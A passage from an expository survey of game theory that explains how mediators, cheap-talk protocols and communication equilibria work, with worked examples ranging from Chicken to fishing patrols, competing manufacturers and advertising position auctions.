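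Because the slope is secret, any one of these numbers is compatible with every type from 0 to 6, but any two determine the line and so reveal the type. If one of the four players later misstates her share, the other three shares still fall on a line, which exposes the false one. With only three players, they could tell that somebody had lied but not who.

Players can also calculate with secrets they cannot see. If everyone adds her share of one secret to her share of another, the results are shares of the sum. Multiplication takes more steps but is also possible. The whole protocol has four phases:

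1. Each player picks a random number and splits both the number and her type among the group.
2. The players add up the random numbers, still in shares, to get a lottery that nobody can bias. From this lottery and the types, they calculate shares of the recommendations that the mediator would have made.
3. Each player sends every other player her share of that player's recommendation.
4. Each player puts together her own recommendation and follows it.

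If a player refuses to share her type, the others use a default type, just as a mediator can treat silence as a report. But she can also share a false type, so the protocol can replace only a weak mediator. No form of cheap talk can replace a strong one, because talking does not verify the players' types.

To prove that the players act optimally after an unexpected message, the paper has to specify what they then believe. It assumes that a player who receives such a message believes that the cheat sent false messages only to her and that the others are still dealing honestly with each other. She therefore expects the others to end up with the right recommendations, and has no reason to change her own behaviour.

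The protocol also works when up to *k* players cheat together, as long as there are more than 3*k* players in total and the cheaters could not gain by cheating if there were a mediator. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (2007) shows that when such conditions fail, players cannot reproduce some mediated equilibria by talking. If messages can arrive late, there must be more than 4*k* players, because nobody can tell a silent player from one whose message is delayed.

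The method in *Unmediated communication in games with (in)complete information* (Laclau, Vida and Azacis, 2024) also needs only four players, but it is closer to Bárány's. The players hold eleven versions of the conversation at once: a main version, six in which a particular pair never talks directly, and four in which a particular player says nothing. If the main version shows no sign of cheating, they use its result. Otherwise they use the result of one of the six that shows no sign of cheating. If all seven show signs of cheating, the players compare what they sent and received, identify the cheater, and use the version in which that player was silent.

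*Achieving Irrational Correlated Equilibria without Mediator* removes the restriction to probabilities that are fractions when there are five or more players. Three players break the desired probabilities into combinations of fractions and encode the recommendations. Two others run the lottery and pass on the encoded recommendations without being able to read them. The players must send each other exact real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits, and the result does not guarantee optimal behaviour after unexpected messages. A designer rarely needs this generality, because if payoffs and priors are fractions, so are the probabilities at every corner of the polytope of communication equilibria, and every weighted sum of payoffs reaches its maximum at some corner.

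| Result | Players needed | Optimal after unexpected messages? | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bárány | 4 | No | No private types; probabilities are fractions |
| Forges | 4 | No | Payoffs and probabilities are fractions |
| Ben-Porath | 4 | Yes | Some equilibrium can serve as a punishment |
| Gerardi | 5 | Yes | Payoffs and probabilities are fractions; every type profile is possible |
| *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* | 4 | Yes | Probabilities are fractions |
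| Laclau and colleagues | 4 | Yes | Probabilities are fractions |
| *Achieving Irrational Correlated Equilibria without Mediator* | 5 | No | Players can send exact real numbers |

Ben-Porath originally claimed his result for three players. His proof contained a serious error, and the correction covers only four or more.

These protocols show what is possible in principle, but they would be an inefficient way to direct traffic. If a million drivers each sent a share of their destination to every other driver, that step alone would take about a trillion messages.

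### Why two players can't do it alone

When only two people talk, each hears everything the other says, so both learn the result of any lottery they hold. In Chicken, the drivers can use a jointly controlled lottery to choose between Nash equilibria. They can each say "heads" or "tails" at the same moment, with the row driver daring if the words match and the column driver daring if they don't. If two players have no private types, such lotteries are all they can achieve by talking. In Chicken, this means they cannot both have an expected payoff above 4⅔, while a mediator can give each of them 5.25.

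The mediator that they need can be very simple. Lehrer and Sorin (1997), in *One-Shot Public Mediated Talk*, describe one that makes a single public announcement and never randomizes. Applied to Chicken, their method has each driver secretly send the mediator a random number from 1 to 4. The mediator looks up the two numbers in this table and announces "A" or "B" to both drivers:

| | Column sends 1 | Column sends 2 | Column sends 3 | Column sends 4 |
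|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row sends 1** | A | A | A | B |
| **Row sends 2** | A | A | B | A |
| **Row sends 3** | A | B | B | B |
| **Row sends 4** | B | A | B | B |

A driver who sent 1 or 2 swerves on "A" and dares on "B", and a driver who sent 3 or 4 does the opposite. Whichever number the row driver sends, both drivers swerve for two of the column driver's four numbers, only the row driver dares for one, and only the column driver dares for the other. These proportions match the probabilities that give each driver 5.25.

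Suppose the row driver sends 1 and hears "A". She should swerve, and she knows that the column driver sent 1, 2 or 3. He will swerve in two of these cases and dare in the third. She would have learned the same from private advice to swerve. Each driver needs a private number to interpret the public announcement.

Lehrer and Sorin prove that a mediator of this kind can reproduce any communication equilibrium whose probabilities are rational numbers. They compare it to an election, which also turns private votes into a public result. Voters can correlate their actions because each knows the result and her own vote.

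Two players can even use a device that takes no input from them. In the sender-receiver game, suppose the device gives each player a private sheet before they talk. The receiver's sheet lists three words, one meaning x and two meaning y. The sender's sheet lists the word to say if she is type a and the word to say if she is type b. The device draws the sheets at random so that type a's word means x half the time and type b's word always means y.

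The outcome is the same as with the unreliable pigeon. Type b sticks to her own word because she can't tell which of the other two means x. With one word for x, two for y and one for z, a similar device can give the receiver 2.5.

*Implementation of communication equilibria by correlated cheap talk* shows that two players can achieve essentially every communication equilibrium of a finite game by receiving suitable private signals and then talking. The conversation may have no fixed limit, but in equilibrium it ends with probability one. Gerardi also cites work by Amparo Urbano and José Vila showing that two players need no outside help if some computational problems are too hard for either of them to solve.

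### What the mediator is worth

*The Value of Mediation in Long Cheap Talk* (Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz, 2023) studies one informed sender and one receiver who can talk for as many rounds as they like. It defines the value of mediation as the best result with a weak mediator divided by the best result with direct talk, so a value of 1 means the mediator adds nothing.

If the receiver has only two actions, the value is 1 for both players. Either their interests differ so much that even a mediator can't convey anything useful, or the receiver does well enough by following the sender's wishes, in which case the sender can name the action she wants.

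With three actions, a mediator can help both players. Suppose there are three equally likely types, numbered 0, 1 and 2, and three actions with the same numbers. The sender gets 1 if the action matches her type, and the receiver gets 1 if the action is the next number, with 0 following 2. Each gets 0 otherwise. Without communication, each expects 1/3. A mediator that tosses a coin to choose between the sender's favourite action and the receiver's gives each an expected payoff of 1/2.

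If the two players talk directly, they must get the same average payoff. If the receiver averaged more, the sender could imitate the type one place back and get the receiver's payoff. If the sender averaged more, the receiver could shift his action one place forward and get the sender's. At most one of them can get 1 at a time, so neither can average more than 1/2. Arieli and colleagues prove that both average strictly less than 1/2 in any conversation.

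A mediator can also benefit an outsider at the players' expense, even when there are only two actions. Another of their examples can be put in terms of car repairs. A mechanic knows whether a car needs a small repair or a full service, and its owner considers both equally likely. Each gets 1 if the owner buys what the car needs, 1/2 if she buys the small repair when the car needs a full service, and 0 if she buys an unnecessary full service. A parts supplier profits only from unnecessary full services.

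Suppose a mediator always recommends a service when the car needs one, and also recommends one half of the time when it doesn't. An owner who hears this recommendation thinks the car needs a service with probability 2/3, which is just enough for her to buy one. A quarter of all owners therefore buy an unnecessary service, and the mechanic has no reason to lie to the mediator. The players average 0.75 with this mediator, while honest direct talk would give them 1 each.

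This cannot happen if the mechanic and the owner talk directly. The owner would buy a service only if the conversation made her more confident that the car needed one, and only the mechanic's messages can do that. A mechanic who knows that a small repair is enough can always choose a message that doesn't make her more confident. Since direct talk never produces an unnecessary service, the value of mediation for the supplier is infinite.

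If at least three senders know the facts, the players can get the same results without a mediator, because three senders and the receiver make up the four players that the protocols need.

### The gap for an expert who wants more

In the most widely studied model of advice, an expert knows a number between 0 and 1, with all numbers equally likely. The decision maker wants the decision to match the number, while the expert wants it to exceed the number by *b*. Each player's loss is the square of the distance between the decision and what that player wants. The expert's average loss equals the decision maker's plus *b*², so both are worse off when their conversation conveys less information.

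With one round of talk, the expert can only say which of several intervals contains the number, and each interval must be 4*b* longer than the one below it. If *b* is 0.2, she can only say whether the number is below 0.1. The decision maker then chooses 0.05 if she says it is and 0.55 if she says it isn't. An expert whose number is exactly 0.1 wants 0.3, which is halfway between these choices, so she is indifferent between the two messages.

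Goltsman and colleagues found that the best mediator reduces the decision maker's mean squared error to *b*(1 − *b*)/3 when *b* is at most 1/2. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* gives a formula for how far one round of talk falls short of this. If the expert uses *j* messages, the most that her bias allows, the error is larger by

(2*j*²*b* − 1)² / (12*j*²).

For *b* = 0.2 and *j* = 2, this is 0.36/48 = 0.0075, which makes the error 14% larger than with the best mediator. The gap varies with the bias:

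| Expert's bias *b* | Messages | Error with one round of talk | Error with the best mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 | 0.0158 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.0308 | 0.0300 |
| 0.125 | 2 | 0.0365 | 0.0365 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.0608 | 0.0533 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0625 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0800 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |

The gap is largest at *b* = 1/4, where the error without the mediator is a third larger than with it. The gap disappears at *b* = 1/2, where the mediator becomes useless too.

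More rounds of conversation can help in this model. Vijay Krishna and John Morgan described conversations in which the expert and the decision maker hold a jointly controlled lottery that affects how the conversation continues. Goltsman and colleagues prove that two rounds of such conversation do as well as the best mediator when *b* is below 1/8, which closes the small gaps in the first two rows. When *b* is between 1/8 and 1/2, no conversation with a fixed number of rounds can match the mediator, and Goltsman and colleagues could not determine how close the best one comes.

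## When is it not enough to study truthful reports and obeyed advice?

If players act only once, the revelation principle lets a designer consider only mediators that ask players for their types and recommend actions. This shortcut can fail when play has several stages or several designers compete. A designer with private information faces another problem, because her choice of mediator may reveal some of it.

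### Games with several stages

In a multistage game, players learn things and act more than once. At each stage, a player tells the mediator what she has just learned and what she did at the previous stage, and the mediator then recommends her next action. Forges showed in 1986 that the revelation principle still holds in these games for Nash equilibrium, for much the same reason as when players act only once.

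However, a Nash equilibrium can depend on a threat that nobody would carry out. Economists therefore often prefer sequential equilibrium, which David Kreps and Robert Wilson introduced in 1982. It requires players to act optimally given their beliefs, even after a surprise. To find these beliefs, we suppose that everyone independently makes every possible mistake with some small probability, work out what each player would conclude, and let the probabilities shrink to zero. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2021) show in *The Revelation Principle in Multistage Games* that the revelation principle fails for sequential equilibrium.

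### A mistake that nobody would report

Their example can be retold with a fishing boat. Nina can fish in the north bay, in the south bay or on a protected reef. A mediator tells her where to go and sends a patrol to one of the bays. Nina gains 1 if the patrol is somewhere else, loses 1 if she is fined, and loses 3 if she goes to the reef, where the rocks tear her nets. She would therefore go to the reef only by mistake. If she did, she would have an even chance of damaging the coral, and only she would know whether she had.

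A magistrate learns whether the patrol met Nina and decides whether to fine her. He loses 1 if he fines her when she hasn't damaged the coral, and gets 0 otherwise.

The designer wants Nina to fish where the patrol can see her. The mediator tosses a coin to choose a bay, sends both Nina and the patrol there, and advises the magistrate to fine her if the patrol doesn't meet her. The fine cancels out any benefit to Nina from going to the other bay. This is a Nash equilibrium, in which the magistrate never hears the advice to fine her.

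If the magistrate did hear advice to fine Nina, he would obey only if he was certain that she had damaged the coral. He can believe that she went to the reef, since some mistakes may be much more likely than others. But the mediator can learn about the coral only from Nina, and after going to the reef she would give whichever report was less likely to get her fined. The advice to fine her therefore can't be more likely when the coral is damaged than when it isn't, so he puts the probability of damage at no more than one half and refuses to fine her. Nina can then safely go to the other bay.

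The mediator can solve this problem with an extra message, which Sugaya and Wolitzky call a free pass:

1. One time in 100, the mediator gives Nina a free pass instead of an instruction. It promises that it will almost certainly ignore what she reports and advise against a fine.
2. Nina then picks a bay at random, but goes to the reef by mistake one time in 100.
3. She reports honestly whether she damaged the coral, because she has almost nothing to lose.
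4. If she reports damage, the mediator breaks its promise one time in 100 and advises a fine.

This chain of events leads to a fine for real damage about once in two million cases. Suppose that after an ordinary instruction, Nina makes each possible mistake once in 100 million cases. A magistrate who hears the advice to fine her is then about 97% sure that she damaged the coral. If we replace "one in 100" with "one in 1,000" and make the other mistakes correspondingly rarer, he is 99.7% sure. In the limit he is certain and obeys, so the threat of a fine keeps Nina in the right bay. The mediator never issues a free pass in the limit, but the magistrate has a reason to believe the advice because a free pass is possible.

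In this game, the mediator could use "go to the reef" as the free pass, because Nina would never follow that recommendation. Sugaya and Wolitzky also construct a game where this fails because the mediator needs every recommendation for its ordinary purpose, but adding one extra message for each player at each stage is always enough.

### Finding the possible outcomes anyway

The designer can still calculate what is possible without considering free passes. In 1986 Myerson defined a sequential communication equilibrium, in which players who haven't lied to the mediator always want to stay honest and obedient, even after a surprise. He showed that its outcomes are those of truthful and obedient Nash equilibria in which nobody ever takes a codominated action. An action is codominated if no belief could justify it, given what the player knows and the assumption that others will avoid such actions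 later. For example, fining Nina is codominated if the patrol met her, since she can't have been on the reef, but not if the patrol missed her.

Myerson's definition allows beliefs that sequential equilibrium rules out. The magistrate could believe that the mediator tends to advise a fine by mistake exactly when Nina has damaged the coral, even if nobody has told the mediator about the damage. In a sequential equilibrium, the mediator's mistakes can depend only on what it knows, so they can depend on the damage only if Nina reports it honestly. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that the two definitions nevertheless lead to the same outcomes if the designer can use any communication system. The designer can delete the codominated actions and solve the usual linear inequalities, but may need the extra message to put the answer into practice.

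The revelation principle itself does hold for a somewhat weaker concept, conditional probability perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which also requires optimal behaviour after surprises but allows more beliefs. For sequential equilibrium, Sugaya and Wolitzky show that it holds in several kinds of games:

- games with only one player besides the mediator;
- games where players only report information and the mediator makes all the decisions;
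- games where players have no private information that affects payoffs, and payoffs simply add up from stage to stage, such as a known game that players repeat a fixed number of times;
- games where each player acts once and cares only about her own action and an unknown fact.

It also holds for any equilibrium in which no player can ever be certain that another has deviated.

A navigation app that persuades drivers to try unfamiliar roads may or may not belong on this list. If each driver makes one trip and there is no congestion, the app only needs to recommend routes. If drivers choose repeatedly and slow each other down, the revelation principle is no longer guaranteed to hold, as Sugaya and Wolitzky (2019) point out in an earlier version of *The Revelation Principle in Multistage Games*.

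These results assume that players can attribute a surprise to a mistake by the mediator. If the magistrate were sure that the mediator's software never failed, he couldn't explain the advice by a free pass and a broken promise. *Sequential Equilibria in Games with Communication* studies a mediator that never makes mistakes. Anyone who receives an unexpected message from it must conclude that another player has deviated, and reports of types and recommended actions are again not enough to reach every possible outcome.

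### Advice about what others have done

In a game with several stages, a mediator can also tell players about each other's past actions. Makris and Renou (2023) extend Bayes correlated equilibrium to such games in *Information design in multistage games*. Their mediator knows everything that has happened so far and gives new advice at each stage.

One of their examples can be put in terms of a baker, who first chooses good or cheap ingredients, and a customer, who then buys a cake or just a coffee without knowing which she chose. The baker's payoff comes first:

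| | Customer buys cake | Customer buys coffee |
|---|---|---|
| **Good ingredients** | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **Cheap ingredients** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Cheap ingredients are better for the baker whatever the customer buys, so without a mediator the customer buys coffee and both get a payoff of 1. If the customer could see the ingredients, the baker would use good ones, the customer would buy cake, and both would get 2.

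A mediator that sees the ingredients can do even better for the baker. It tosses a coin to decide which ingredients to tell her to use, then recommends cake to the customer if she obeys and coffee if she doesn't. A customer who hears "cake" thinks the ingredients are equally likely to be good or cheap. He expects 1 from either purchase, so he is willing to obey. The baker gets 2 for using good ingredients when told to and would get only 1 for disobeying, so she obeys too. Her average payoff is 2.5, and no other information could give her more, because the customer can always get 1 by buying coffee.

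The mediator couldn't achieve this by giving all its advice at the start, since its advice to the customer depends on what the baker has done. It also has to be able to check her ingredients. If it had to ask her what she used, she would always use cheap ones and give whichever answer was more likely to sell a cake.

Makris and Renou prove that these equilibria, as in single-stage games, describe every outcome that could arise if players had extra information, such as what banks learn between a central bank's weekly auctions. The proof treats the extra information as messages from a mediator and applies the revelation principle, so it also works for other equilibrium concepts for which the principle holds.

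### When the designer already knows her type

So far the designer has had no private information when choosing a rule. But a platform may know how good its product is before it decides how users will communicate. Koessler and Skreta (2026), in *Informed communication equilibrium*, study a designer who is also a player and chooses the mediator after learning her type. Players can communicate only through the mediator, which still has to rely on everyone's reports, including the designer's.

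Suppose a player with private information chooses the mediator. If her choice depended on her type, it would reveal something about that type. Myerson showed in 1983 that we can assume all types choose the same mediator, because the mediator can pass on any information her choice would have revealed. But each type must be willing to choose that mediator, and the other players may draw conclusions about her type if she chooses a different one.

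Koessler and Skreta call a communication equilibrium that survives this test an informed communication equilibrium. Let *U*(*t*) be what type *t* of the designer gets in a given communication equilibrium. It survives exactly when the game without communication has an equilibrium, under some belief about the designer's type, in which her payoffs *S*(*t*) satisfy

*U*(*t*) ≥ *S*(*t*) for every type *t*.

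The condition is necessary because the designer can always choose a mediator that says nothing, and the players' response must not make that choice attractive to any type of designer. It is also sufficient, because players can respond to any other unexpected mediator by ignoring it and acting as they would without communication.

In the sender-receiver game, for example, the receiver's best rule gives each type of sender a payoff of 4/3. Type b would prefer no mediator if the receiver then played y, which would give her 2. But he may infer from her refusal that she is type b and play z, the worst action for both types. Every communication equilibrium of this game therefore survives if the sender chooses the mediator.

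### A good rule that does not survive

In other games, the test rules out the mediator that the designer would have chosen before learning her type. In Koessler and Skreta's example, a developer promotes a new technology to three firms. She is type 1 with probability 3/4 and type 2 otherwise. Firm 1 wants to adopt the technology only if the probability of type 1 is below 1/2, firm 2 only if it is above 3/4, and firm 3 only if it is above 7/10. At its threshold, each firm is indifferent.

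A type 1 developer gets 3 if firm 1 adopts and 0 if it doesn't. A type 2 developer gets 0 if firm 1 adopts and 1 if it doesn't. There are two exceptions: type 1 suffers a loss if only firms 1 and 2 adopt, and type 2 suffers one if only firm 2 adopts. The mediator can use these losses to keep the developer honest:

| Developer's report | Firms that the mediator tells to adopt |
|---|---|
| "Type 1" | All three with probability 1/3, only firm 2 with probability 2/3 |
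| "Type 2" | Firms 1 and 2 |

Either type would risk a loss by claiming to be the other. The firms are also willing to obey. When firm 1 hears "adopt", for instance, the two types are equally likely, so it is just willing to do so. This is the best rule for the developer before she learns her type:

| | Type 1 gets | Type 2 gets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mediator | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |
| Best rule in advance | 1 | 0 | 3/4 |

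But if she already knows her type, at least one type will prefer a silent mediator however the firms respond. If firm 1 is certain to adopt after silence, type 1 gets 3 instead of 1. If there is any chance that it won't, type 2 gets more than 0. This leaves only the payoffs possible without a mediator, so the developer loses the whole benefit of mediation by choosing the mediator after she learns her type.

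Even a designer with no private information will reject some correlated equilibria, because she won't choose a mediator that gives her less than her worst Nash equilibrium. In Chicken this rules out no correlated equilibria, since a driver can always get 2 by swerving, which is also the least she gets in any Nash equilibrium. In another of Koessler and Skreta's games, however, one correlated equilibrium gives the designer 3, which is less than the 4 she gets in the only Nash equilibrium.

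The timing makes no difference in several cases. If some outcome is the worst for every type of designer and the players would bring it about under some belief, every communication equilibrium survives. War can be such an outcome in peace talks. The same is true in games with one sender and one receiver if the receiver chooses the mediator, or if the sender, like the laptop seller, wants the same thing whatever the facts are. More generally, any outcome the designer could achieve through public statements to the other players survives.

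The test often leaves many outcomes, so Salamanca's *Mediation Design by an Informed Party* uses stricter tests to narrow them down for an expert who knows which of two states is true. Verified information makes the problem harder, because players can't simply ignore evidence from an unexpected mediator. *Informed Information Design* finds that here too, the mechanism that is best before the designer learns the facts may not be best afterwards. It remains best if it is also optimal once all the information is out.

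### When designers compete

A driver who uses two navigation apps can tell each one where she is going and what the other has told her. Attar, Campioni and colleagues (2025) show in *Keeping the Agents in the Dark* that such reports can change what designers achieve, even when the people who report to them take no actions of their own. A single designer who makes all the decisions cannot gain by sending those people private messages, but competing designers may.

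Here is one of their examples, retold with two manufacturers, East and West, that sell through the same two retailers, Rita and Sam. Rita knows whether demand is low (probability 1/4) or high. West has two production plans, and East has four. Each combination of demand and West's plan requires a different plan from East. Both manufacturers get 10 if East chooses the right plan and lose money otherwise. The manufacturers can't communicate directly, so East has to learn demand and West's plan from the retailers.

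Suppose that East knows West's plan and relies on Rita to report demand. Her payoffs are these:

| | West uses plan 1 | West uses plan 2 | Average if plan 1 has probability 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low demand, Rita reports "low" | 3 | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| Low demand, Rita reports "high" | 5 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| High demand, Rita reports "high" | 9 | 5 | 7.67 |
| High demand, Rita reports "low" | 7 | 9 | 7.67 |

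If Rita knew West was using plan 1, she would lie when demand was low, and if she knew it was using plan 2, she would lie when demand was high. She is willing to be honest whether demand is low or high only if she thinks plan 1 has a probability of exactly 2/3. East therefore has to learn West's plan through the retailers without Rita finding it out.

West can arrange this by privately giving each retailer a number, either 1 or 2. It uses plan 1 if the numbers match, which happens two-thirds of the time, and plan 2 if they don't. A retailer learns nothing about the plan from its own number alone. Both retailers pass their numbers to East, which compares them. If either retailer misreported its number, East would choose the wrong plan, and that retailer would lose at least 1 on average. Attar and colleagues prove that without such private signals, the manufacturers can't both be sure of getting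 10, however many different messages the retailers can send. Only the retailers' messages would then coordinate the manufacturers' choices, and the retailers would choose messages that suited themselves.

Private signals can also protect a designer from her competitors. In another example, one designer's gain is the other's loss, and three people report to both. Without private signals, the three can help one designer punish the other by holding her to a payoff of 5, the lowest possible. With private signals, the second designer can choose her action at random and reveal it to only one of the three. In some cases this person then wants the same outcome as she does and would use any influence he had to weaken the punishment. The other two lack either the information or the incentive to carry it out without him, so she gets at least 5⅙. If she told both of the people who know the facts, each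 could stop the other from weakening the punishment, and it would work again.

Attar and colleagues suggest that auctioneers might likewise benefit from telling only some bidders the reserve price, and that manufacturers could use private signals to collude without an explicit agreement.

They also prove a new revelation principle for competing designers. Each designer sends private signals, then asks people to report both their types and the signals they received from other designers. One round of signals followed by one round of reports can reproduce any equilibrium outcome, even if the original communication went on for many rounds. The signals must come from a continuous range, such as all the numbers between 0 and 1, because two or three possible signals may not be enough for everything the designers want to coordinate.

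## What changes when a mediator can act for the players?

A mediator that acts for the players can get them to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, but advice can't. In one version of the game, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0.

Suppose that each player can either choose her own move or hand it over to the mediator. The mediator cooperates for both players if both hand over. If only one does, it defects for that player. The game becomes:

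| | Hands over | Cooperates | Defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hands over** | 3, 3 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Cooperates** | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defects** | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player hands over to the mediator, a player gets 3 by doing the same and at most 1 otherwise. Handing over is at least as good as either alternative whatever the other player does. Both players defecting is still an equilibrium, because a player whose opponent defects gets 1 whether she defects or hands over.

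*Game-Theoretic Recommendations* (Tennenholtz, 2008) describes this mediator for a prisoner's dilemma with slightly different payoffs. The mediator can't force anyone to use it, but players who do can't take their moves back. How it acts for them depends on which players chose not to use it.

### Replacing obedience with threats

Let *x* be a player's expected payoff when everyone hands over. If she alone stays out, let *ν*(*c*) be the probability that the mediator plays *c* for the others. Handing over is an equilibrium if, for every player and every action *b*,

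*x* ≥ Σ *ν*(*c*) *u*(*b*, *c*),

where the sum runs over *c*. The mediator can make *ν* as harsh as the game allows, so it can bring about any outcome that gives each player at least as much as she could get if the others did their worst to her. In Chicken, advice could give both drivers at most 5.25 on average. A mediator that acts can swerve for both and give them 6 each. If one of them stays out, it dares for the other, and the driver who stayed out gets at most 2.

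The mediator can also use a lottery to assign actions that the losers would not take if they were only advised to. Davis, Liben-Nowell and colleagues give an example in *Mediated Equilibria in Load-Balancing Games* that can be adapted to 100 people who each send a job to a fast or a slow server. Each user of the fast server has a cost of 0, unless all 100 people choose it, in which case each has a cost of 1. The slow server always has a cost of 1.01. Nobody would follow advice to use the slow server, so with advice alone everyone has a cost of 1. A mediator that acts for the players can send one person's job, chosen at random, to the slow server and the rest to the fast one, which reduces each person's expected cost to about 0.01. The person chosen would prefer to switch but can't, because she handed over her job before the draw. If someone refuses to hand over a job, the mediator sends everyone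 else's to the fast server, so the person who refused has a cost of at least 1.

Monderer and Tennenholtz (2009), in *Strong mediated equilibrium*, developed the general theory for games without private types. One of their results is that a mediator can achieve the highest possible total payoff *W* in any symmetric game, meaning one in which all *n* players are interchangeable. It takes the best plan and assigns the roles at random, so each player expects *W*/*n*. The following argument shows that it can always deter a player from staying out:

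1. Suppose she chooses her action by some lottery. If all the others used the same lottery, everyone would have the same expected payoff, which could not be more than *W*/*n*.
2. Whatever lottery she uses, the others therefore have a response that gives her at most *W*/*n*.
3. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, the others also have a single joint lottery that gives her at most *W*/*n* whatever she does. The mediator uses this lottery if she stays out.

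### "Strong" can also mean safe from groups

Monderer and Tennenholtz use "strong" in a different sense from Kearns and colleagues, taking it from Aumann's 1959 concept of strong equilibrium. In a strong equilibrium, no group of players can change their actions together so that every member gains. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is a Nash equilibrium but not a strong one, since both players would gain by cooperating. When both players let the mediator act for them, no joint change gives both a payoff above 3, so this is a strong mediated equilibrium.

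Deterring groups is harder than deterring individuals. Tennenholtz reports that in a symmetric game with *n* players, a mediator can achieve the highest total payoff and deter every group of up to *k* players if *n* is divisible by *k*! (the product of the numbers from 1 to *k*). With 120 players, the size of Israel's parliament, this works for groups of up to five, because 120 is 5!. If *n* isn't divisible by *k*!, a mediator may or may not be able to do this. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that the number of possible groups grows exponentially with the number of players, which makes strong mediated equilibria hard for learning algorithms to find.

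Mediators that act also differ in what they can see. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz, in *Routing Mediators*, compare how well mediators with different information can deter groups of players from deviating together. The mediator in *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) sees the actions of players who don't delegate to it. Each player names an action and decides whether the mediator may change it. In a restaurant reservation example, the mediator moves one diner to a restaurant with spare capacity, which helps that diner and another without hurting anyone who has delegated.

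### Adding payments

Threats work less well when players differ. In another example from Davis and colleagues, one job has size 1 and the other has size 2.41. Each user's cost is the total size of the jobs on her server, multiplied by 3.83 if it is the slow server. The best plan sends the small job to the slow server, where its owner's cost is 3.83. But she can refuse the mediator and use the fast server, where her cost would be 3.41 even if the mediator sent the large job there too. The mediator therefore can't get the total cost, weighted by job size, below 1.21 times the optimum.

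Moving the small job would save the large job's owner 1 and cost the small job's owner 0.41, so a payment between them could solve the problem. *Equilibrium with Internal Transfers* (2026) studies mediators that offer players a binding plan of actions and payments. A player joins if her payoff, after any payment, is at least what she could get if the others tried to make her payoff as low as possible. The large job's owner could pay the small job's owner 0.5. Their costs would then be 2.91 and 3.33, and both would prefer this to 3.41.

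The money can also come from outside the game. In *K-Implementation* (2004), Monderer and Tennenholtz consider a sponsor that sees which actions players take and can promise them rewards, but can't fine them or act for them. Two users each choose a fast or a slow service provider. A user alone on the fast provider gets 6, and a user alone on the slow one gets 4. If they share a provider, each gets 3 on the fast one or 2 on the slow one. The sponsor promises the first user 10 if both choose the fast provider, and promises the second user 10 if both choose the slow one. The first user then does better on the fast provider whatever the second does, and the second does better on the slow one whatever the first does. They therefore choose different providers, so the sponsor pays nothing.

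In general, the least a sponsor has to pay for an outcome is the sum of what each player could gain by deviating alone. This sum is zero exactly when the outcome is a Nash equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player could gain 2 by defecting, so the sponsor can get cooperation by promising 2 to anyone who cooperates, but then has to pay both players a total of 4. A mediator that can act for the players gets the same result without paying anything.

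Private types can make payments useless. Suppose that, against some move of the other player, a player of type 1 gets 0 from going up and 7 from going down, while type 2 gets 5 and 4. The sponsor wants type 1 to go up and type 2 to go down. It must pay type 1 at least 7 more for going up than for going down, and type 2 at least 1 more for going down than for going up. But it sees only moves, not types, so it has to offer both types the same payments, and no payments can meet both conditions.

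### Bidding for players whose values are private

Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2009), in *Mediators in position auctions*, study a mediator that acts on reports it can't check and needs no prior. Their simplest example is an auction with two bidders, in which the higher bidder wins and pays her own bid. The mediator follows these rules:

- If both bidders use it, it bids the lower of the two reported values for the bidder who reported more, and half of that for the other.
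- If only one bidder uses it, it bids her full reported value for her.

Suppose Ida values the object at $10 and Otto values it at $6. The mediator bids $6 for Ida and $3 for Otto, so Ida wins and makes $4. If she reported any other value above $6, she would still pay $6, and if she reported less than $6, she would lose. If she bid for herself, the mediator would bid $6 for Otto, and she would have to bid at least that much to win. Otto would have to pay at least $10 to beat Ida. Neither can gain by deviating, whatever their values, so honesty is an ex-post Nash equilibrium.

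An adviser could not achieve this with the same bids. If it told Ida to bid $6, she would realise that Otto was about to bid $3, and she would bid just over that. If it instead advised the bidder with the lower reported value to bid one cent less than the other, Ida could claim that the object was worth $1 to her. The adviser would then tell Otto to bid $1, and Ida could bid $1.01 and make $8.99. She can't use this double deviation of lying and then disobeying when the mediator bids for her, because her false report determines her own bid as well as Otto's. A mediator that acts for the players therefore only has to deter them from lying and from staying out.

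The mediator could discourage Ida from staying out by bidding twice Otto's value on his behalf when she doesn't join. But if she then bid very little, Otto would win and pay $12 for something worth $6 to him. Ashlagi and colleagues therefore look for mediators that never cause an honest player to lose money.

Their main application is to the auctions in which search engines sell advertising positions. Suppose the top position brings 200 clicks and the second brings 100, and three advertisers value a click at $12, $10 and $8. Each winner pays the next-highest bid for every click. The mediator tries to produce the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves outcome, in which each winner pays for the loss her presence causes the others. Without the top advertiser, each of the other two would get 100 more clicks, worth $1,000 and $800, so she should pay $1,800, or $9 a click. The second advertiser should pay $8 a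 click for taking 100 clicks from the third.

The mediator achieves this by bidding $9 for the second advertiser, $8 for the third and anything higher than $9 for the first. If one advertiser stays out, the mediator bids the others' full values. The first advertiser makes $600 by joining. If she stayed out, she would pay $10 a click for the top position or $8 for the second, and would make $400 either way.

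Such mediators exist for every position auction that meets three conditions: each winner's price depends only on lower bids, prices never fall when bids rise, and some set of bids leads to the desired outcome. If winners pay their own bids and there are two or more positions, ties can put advertisers in the wrong order. For example, suppose there are two positions, and one advertiser values a click at $10 and the rest at $5. Both winners should pay $5, so the mediator would have to bid $5 for each, and the auction's tie-breaking rule might put a $5 advertiser on top. If earlier bids win ties, the mediator can avoid this by submitting the $10 advertiser's bid first.

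### Honesty without obedience

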